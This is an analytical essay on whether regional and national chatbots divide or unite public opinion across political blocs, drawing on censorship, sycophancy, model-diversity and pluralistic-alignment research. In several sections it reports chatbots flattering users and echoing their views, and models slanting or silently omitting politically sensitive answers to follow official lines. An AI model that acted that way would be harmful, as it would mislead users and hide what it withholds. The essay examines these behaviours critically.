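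A d0 of zero also describes people who would otherwise have read nothing about a topic. If neither a Brazilian nor a Russian would have looked up a protest in Xinjiang before chatbots, their older sources can't have divided them on it, so the whole difference between the chatbots' answers counts as new division. Obscure foreign disputes may therefore divide chatbot users more than famous ones do, although fewer people ask about them.

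The formula assumes that a model and an older source are equally convincing. If people moved a tenth of the way towards a model but only a twentieth towards a newspaper, the gap between two blocs could grow even if each model exactly repeated its country's newspapers. With half the users asking and both distances at 60, the gap would grow by 0.6 points instead of staying the same. The estimate also leaves out repeated use and any effect on people who hear the answer second-hand.

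In line with the smaller results in the table, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes how people understand politics. However, the paper counts state control over AI development among the areas where the effects could be greatest, because governments could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

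### How far apart were people's sources before chatbots?

In China, d0 was already large on sensitive subjects. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, which people in mainland China are more likely to use. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike had no entry on the "June 4th Incident", the Chinese name for the Tiananmen crackdown, or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

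Baidu reviews every edit to its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, before publication, and editors must register under their real names. On pages about national leaders and other sensitive subjects, they may cite only government media. The site's guidelines also prohibit "reactionary content" that "maliciously evaluates the current national system", according to *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (2022). But many of its articles were copies of Wikipedia's, so people inside and outside China were sometimes reading the same text on ordinary subjects.

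Yang and Roberts also compared word embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so researchers can check, for example, whether "democracy" is closer to words like "stability" or words like "chaos". The associations differed significantly between the two encyclopedias for democracy, freedom, protest and events in Chinese history. Programs that classified news headlines as positive or negative also gave different results depending on which encyclopedia the embeddings came from.

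Those programs were much simpler than today's models, but the result helps explain why a Chinese model might change little inside China. Users of a model trained on Baidu Baike would get much of what they would have read there anyway, so d would stay close to d0.

The Beijing experiment indicates roughly how much the older sources mattered. Students who received both access and encouragement became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. On all the outcomes combined, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or about 0.2 standard deviations if the scores followed a bell curve. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, which puts the sample at about 1,400, reports that these students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. Domestic sources had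 therefore already left most students with different knowledge and opinions than they would have had if they had also read foreign news.

A Chinese chatbot could still affect the minority who read foreign sources. Suppose they make up 5% of the population and the chatbot's position is 30 points from the average of what they used to read. Suppose also that 40% of them use the chatbot, half of those users ask it about the issue, and each who asks moves a tenth of the way toward its position. The group's average would then move by 0.6 points, and the whole country's by only 0.03. The political effect might be larger than these figures suggest, because VPN users tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in international affairs, as Roberts found.

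National sources can also differ widely without censorship. Creanga and colleagues compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia (now part of Romania) and Hungary. Only two of the 119 sources cited appeared in more than one edition. Their AI classifier, which largely agreed with human annotators, rated 91% of the Romanian article's citations as pro-Romanian. It rated 23% of the Hungarian article's citations as pro-Romanian and 25% as pro-Hungarian. Editors naturally cite books in languages they can read, so the editions could share this few sources without any political motive.

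Open sources can change in ways that Baidu Baike's rules would prevent. For nearly 20 years, the Russian Wikipedia's articles on Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, barely mentioned Soviet deportations, but the 2024 version included them. Creanga and colleagues suggest that editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though they haven't confirmed this. A researcher who measured d0 before that change could have overestimated or underestimated what a chatbot later added to the gap, depending on the subject.

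The effect of a regional model should be larger where people previously read a mixture of sources. In a hypothetical African country, older sources average 50 on a scale from Washington's position on an issue (0) to Beijing's (100), and a Chinese chatbot's answers average 80. If a fifth of the population used the chatbot, half of those users asked it about the issue, and each moved a tenth of the way towards its answers, the country's average would move 0.3 points closer to China and further from the United States. A gap would also open between the chatbot's users and neighbours who used ChatGPT. The same model could therefore increase division within a country and between some blocs while reducing it between others.

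Roberts warned in 2017 that separate media would probably "drive a wedge" between how the American and Chinese publics understand politics. Judging by the encyclopedias and the Beijing experiment, Chinese models would mostly maintain that division, and a new one is more likely in countries where Chinese and American models compete for users.

### The case that chatbots bring people together

Some writers expect chatbots to reverse the divisions they blame on social media. In a March 2026 essay quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media gave power to the beliefs and biases of the masses, whereas language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, according to the Ukrainian site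 Hvylya.

There are good reasons to expect some convergence between models. The Argument points out that developers train their models on similar text, in which newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals are prominent, and then train them to favour mainstream expert views. Kotran (2026) argues in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that companies also have a commercial reason to make models accurate, because lawyers, bankers and consultants pay for them. A recommender feed makes money by holding people's attention, and its posts don't have to be true to do that.

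Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea with survey data on Americans' political beliefs. Every chatbot tested nudged people with extreme views towards more moderate ones. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

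James Rosen-Birch pointed out in a reply for UnHerd (2026) that no people took part in these conversations. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the old one (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). Rosen-Birch objects that the persuasion study behind this assumption tested models that were instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show that ordinary conversations move people a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position.

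The 80/20 rule, which gives a user's opinion 80% of the weight and the chatbot's reply 20%, makes convergence almost unavoidable. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a political scale and a chatbot replies at 50 to both, they move to 18 and 82, and the gap between them falls from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot flatters them a little by replying at 30 to the first and 70 to the second, they move to 14 and 86, and the gap still falls to 72. Any reply milder than the user's opinion counts as moderation. The test is therefore useful evidence that chatbots' replies are milder than hardliners' views, but it can't show whether those replies would change hardliners' minds.

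Rosen-Birch also accused Burn-Murdoch of ignoring chatbots' tendency to flatter. That seems unfair, since the article reports that the nudge towards the centre remained even when chatbots had information about the user's politics.

Evidence from real people is mixed. Mihm's *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026) cites a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views. But in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, private conversations with models did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

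The convergence argument may not apply to relations between blocs, even if it is right about Americans. Mihm compares chatbots to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a few networks gave most of the country the same news and marginalised dissenting voices. Soviet television gave its viewers a very different account of events, so people on each side of the Cold War could agree with their neighbours about the world and still share little with people on the other side. Chatbots would have the same effect if each bloc's models led their users towards a different centre.

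How far this happens depends on the question. Kelsey Piper, a writer for The Argument, asked ChatGPT, Claude and a version of DeepSeek V3.2 the same 15 questions in several languages, and found that all three tended to express liberal, secular values. But DeepSeek V3.2 often used official Chinese phrases when CEIAS asked it about sensitive topics. DeepSeek may therefore move its users' views closer to Americans' on religion or family life but further away on Taiwan. Experts in Beijing and Washington can agree about vaccines, but experts across blocs have no consensus on sovereignty disputes for a model to follow.

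### Flattery and personal answers

Chatbots that adapt to each user could recreate some of the division within blocs that people feared from recommender systems. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots statements of opinion and found that all five tended to agree with the user, though to different degrees. Those chatbots are now old, and agreement alone doesn't make an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, because a chatbot can flatter users without leading them to distrust outsiders.

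A chatbot that flatters people would mostly leave their opinions unchanged. Suppose that two neighbours hold opinions at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, and each moves a tenth of the way towards a chatbot's reply. If it replies at 50 to both, they move to 32 and 68. If it repeats their own opinions back to them, neither moves. They move apart only if it exaggerates their opinions, for example by replying at 20 and 80, which would move them to 29 and 71. Agreement could also make them more confident without changing their positions, which might leave them less willing to listen to each other, but this example doesn't measure confidence.

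Users can also ask for one-sided answers, as Ortu and colleagues did when they requested revisionist history. The Argument acknowledges that people can get the best case for almost any position this way, but replies that a few companies still control the models that produce these answers, much as a few institutions controlled what the early presses printed.

A single global model that flatters its users could behave somewhat like several regional models across blocs. If the average user in one country starts at 40 and the average user in another at 60, a model that agrees with both will give them answers 20 points apart, even if no government requires it. That would keep the model from narrowing the existing gap, though it wouldn't widen it.

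Content rules would make chatbots flatter users unevenly. A Chinese chatbot can safely agree with a user who praises Beijing's policy on Taiwan, but its developer has strong reasons to stop it from agreeing with a critic. If the supporter's approval of the policy starts at 80 and the chatbot also answers at 80, the supporter's view doesn't change. If a critic who starts at 30 gets the same answer and moves a tenth of the way toward it, they end up at 35. The two users would then be closer together, and their country's average would be further from that of a bloc whose models answered at 30.

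## Would one global model be better for knowledge than several regional ones?

A single global model would probably narrow the gap between blocs, but it would also give everyone the same mistakes. This is the main argument for having several models, even if they leave blocs further apart. It has three premises:

1. All models make mistakes.
2. If everyone relies on the same model, its mistakes are likely to go unnoticed.
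3. Models built independently make different mistakes, so comparing their answers exposes some of them.

A mistake shared by most researchers can last for decades. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 30 years later, and went on to win a Nobel Prize for their work.

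In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet quantified the benefit of independent judgement. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his result. If the members of a group are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three always give the same verdict, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

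Independence also makes mistakes easier to notice. When only one or two of the independent judges are wrong, the disagreement shows that something needs checking. They are all wrong in only 2.7% of cases, whereas the identical judges are all wrong in 30% of cases and never disagree.

Condorcet's jury theorem fails when the judges are usually wrong. If misleading evidence made each of three judges right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time. Independence is also hard to achieve. As *Jury Theorems* explains, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, a language or a way of thinking. Dietrich and List make a similar criticism of Condorcet's independence assumption in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. When companies train their models on much the same web pages, one misleading page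 can cause the same error in all of them.

### Can less communication help?

Philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows how sharing all results can spread a mistake. In his example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They start out 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that the new treatment is better, so only the last two try it. Both happen to get misleading results. When they share these results, everyone's confidence falls below 50%, nobody tests the new treatment again, and the mistake becomes permanent. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another test.

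Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers who shared results only with their two neighbours in a ring found the better treatment more often than researchers who all shared with one another, but they took longer.

This advantage is limited to hard problems. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that the treatments in Zollman's simulations had almost identical success rates, 50% and 50.1%. With six researchers and a better treatment that worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was only about 2%. When the better treatment worked 53% of the time, the advantage effectively disappeared. They conclude that reducing communication is generally bad advice, although a community does benefit from holding a variety of opinions for a while. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* notes that this variety can also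 do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

Even in Zollman's most reliable groups, every researcher could learn from all the others, at least indirectly. In four of the five best networks of six researchers, removing any one link would have split the group in two. Blocs whose people never saw one another's answers would be more like the group after that split. Zollman's researchers also ran their own tests and reported the results honestly, so they are a poor model for a chatbot that must follow an official line.

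### When a government fixes the answer

A judge who gives the same verdict whatever the evidence adds nothing to a jury. Suppose two independent judges are each right 70% of the time, and a third always votes to acquit. When acquittal is correct, the majority is wrong only if both of the other judges are wrong, so it is right 91% of the time. When acquittal is incorrect, both of the others must be right, which happens 49% of the time. If both cases are equally common, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one good judge alone. If acquittal is correct in only a fifth of cases, this falls to 57.4%.

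A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated a strategy that the tobacco industry used against research linking smoking to cancer. In the simulation, scientists test two theories, and policy makers learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist shows the policy makers only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse theory. In many simulations, the scientists came to believe the better theory while the policy makers became almost certain of the worse one. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to mislead.

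The policy makers in this model took every result at face value. Real people might be more sceptical if they knew that someone had selected the evidence, but a chatbot's omissions give them no sign of this.

A person who consults several biased models could learn more than from any one of them, if the models leave out different things. Chinese and American companies, for example, have little reason to hide wrongdoing by each other's countries.

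Comparing models from different blocs would help most, but it is also the hardest comparison to make. Someone in mainland China who compares Doubao with Qwen, both Chinese models, may never learn what both leave out, and few Americans or Europeans use a Chinese chatbot. The diversity argument therefore supports giving everyone access to several independently built models much more than it supports each bloc having its own.

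### How similar are models already?

A single global model would change less if existing models already gave similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. The average scores for pairs of different models were between 0.71 and 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 and America's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

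These scores are less striking than they look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. That doesn't explain all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied.

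Having several models adds less diversity if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies.

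Some questions are harder than others, which could make independent models fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the earlier study, allowed for difficulty in the same data. The excess agreement between models then shrank greatly and in some cases reversed. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models shared a blind spot, this method would treat the affected questions as hard and hide the problem. Jo and colleagues accept that they can't tell which explanation is correct.

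Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. However, each error is a model's forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, this creates a correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

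Models from different countries also agree on much of ordinary politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared 66 models from five countries on a Swiss election questionnaire and found that a model's country made no detectable difference to its political position. Leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more closely (92.3%) than Swiss politicians from the same party did (88.6%). The scoring makes both figures look high, since two respondents would score about 94% even if one answered "yes" to every question and the other "rather yes". The models' agreement is also unsurprising because neither Beijing nor Washington has much of an official line on Swiss policy.

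The evidence suggests that models from different countries are often poor checks on one another, partly because developers train them on similar text and on other models' outputs. Their answers do differ on subjects such as Taiwan, but this is partly because of government rules.

### Different values, the same facts

Models share some values that many of their users don't hold. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had answered. One survey covers moral principles such as loyalty and equality, and the other covers whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This tilt was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models on the survey about actions, and it didn't detectably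 differ between the two groups of models on the survey about principles. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed little.

Part of the tilt on the survey of moral principles may come from the human answers. The average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans' responses than to those of individual Chinese people, so Americans may be easier to match. This can't explain all of the tilt, because all 20 models tilted further toward Americans than the average Chinese response did.

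*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that Chinese and American models differ in much the same ways as the two countries' publics. For example, the Chinese models' answers were more accepting of unpaid internships. But the study compared only two models from each country, and each pair answered in its own country's language, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of origin. Both findings could also be true, since a Chinese model may be closer to Chinese values than an American model is and still be closer to American values than to Chinese ones.

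Regional models could serve people better on questions without a single correct answer. Families in Seoul and Stockholm may reasonably disagree about whether adults should live with their ageing parents, and a model that gave everyone the Swedish answer would be a worse adviser in Seoul. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it gives no reason to want the two cities to agree. One exception is safety, where *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on how varied models' outputs are, notes that developers want uniform behaviour and count any departure from the rules as a failure.

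Regional variation is much harder to defend on established facts, such as how many people signed a petition. But many contested questions combine facts and values. For example, who governs Taiwan today is a factual question, while who ought to govern it depends partly on how much weight a person gives to history, territory and the wishes of the island's residents.

Governments can also blur the distinction between facts and values. Russia's official list of traditional values includes "historical memory", so its planned values check could require models to uphold an account of the past as a value. A sensible test is whether evidence could show an answer to be wrong. If it could, adapting the answer to local values will make some people less well informed.

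### Sovereign models and self-determination

Supporters of "sovereign" AI want countries to have their own models. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) defines these as models developed mainly by domestic companies or institutions, usually in line with a national AI plan or with public money, and presented as alternatives to the dominant English-centred models. *Sovereign AI* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models, and that India is spending about $1.14 billion on computing power and on tools for its many languages.

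The best case for regional models is self-determination. If chatbots answer schoolchildren's questions and help officials write policy, a country has good reason to want a say in how they behave. Indians can't vote on the rules that a company in San Francisco writes for its model, and a small country may have too few customers to influence a foreign company. Domestic developers may also put more work into languages that global companies neglect.

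However, a government's views can differ from its public's. Officials wrote the rules on political answers in China and Russia, and people who disagree with those rules have few ways to change them. Ola's Indian chatbot did little to help Indians govern themselves when it declined to criticise Narendra Modi's government. The same objection applies to global models, because nobody elected OpenAI. A sovereign model has a stronger claim to represent a people if they can read its rules, challenge them in court or parliament, and use a competitor.

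A nation has no single set of values for a model to represent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched people's views as 15 social factors combined, including education, income and religion. The models were closer to the views of richer and better-educated people, and furthest from those of Muslims. A model tuned to a country's average opinion could therefore match the country better overall but still match some groups within it poorly.

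Sovereign models also have commercial backers. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), the chip maker Nvidia promotes them as a way to "codify your culture, your society's intelligence". The paper warns that such language can be used to justify exploiting the workers who label and prepare the data, in the name of preserving their culture.

Some sovereign models are less independent than their name suggests. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* counts some models adapted from Meta's Llama 3 as sovereign. Such a model may suit local users better, but it probably shares many of Llama's mistakes, which makes it less useful as a check on American models.

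### Models that set out the dispute

One practical compromise is for models everywhere to state the main competing positions and tell users what they are withholding. The first half of this has a research field behind it, called pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) is an early statement of the idea. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions:

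- An Overton model gives all the reasonable views on a subject. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable.
- A steerable model adopts the perspective of a particular group or culture.
- A distributional model gives different answers about as often as people in some population would.

Only an Overton model, which presents several defensible views, would reliably tell readers in Beijing and Taipei what the other side believes. A steerable model could give each of them their own side's case, and a distributional one would mostly repeat what their neighbours think. An Overton model also seems technically feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method intended to teach even a single small model to do this.

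Deciding which views belong in the answer is harder. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures. Coverage is the share of defensible views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that are defensible. Suppose a panel finds five defensible views on a dispute, and a model gives four views, three of which are on the panel's list. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but this would lower its validity.

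Both scores depend on who is on the panel. A panel in Beijing might leave Taiwanese independence off the list, while one in Taipei would certainly include it. Two regional models could then each score 100% and still give their users different accounts of what the dispute is about. The scores could measure shared ground only if the panel had members from both sides.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead measures neutrality by whether people on different political sides approve of an answer to a similar degree. This suits disputes about values, but it could penalise accurate answers about facts. Ukrainians would probably approve of a true account of the killings in Bucha more than supporters of the Kremlin would, and softening it until both approved equally would make it less accurate.

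Presenting both sides can mislead people. Weatherall and colleagues found that journalists who try to be fair can have the same effect as a propagandist. If nine studies in ten support one theory and a reporter describes one study from each side, readers will think the evidence is evenly split. A model should therefore state established facts plainly, present competing positions only on questions that the evidence leaves open, and say how strong the evidence is for each.

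The second half of the compromise, disclosure, seems to be largely untested. In principle, a chatbot could simply tell users that local law prevents it from discussing part of a subject, making the omission visible. A partial answer with a notice might also annoy users less than a refusal.

Governments that censor the most have the strongest reason to forbid such notices, because visible censorship can prompt people to look for the information elsewhere. Disclosure is more realistic for companies outside China that build products on Chinese open-weight models. They could test a model on sensitive subjects before release and publish what it leaves out.
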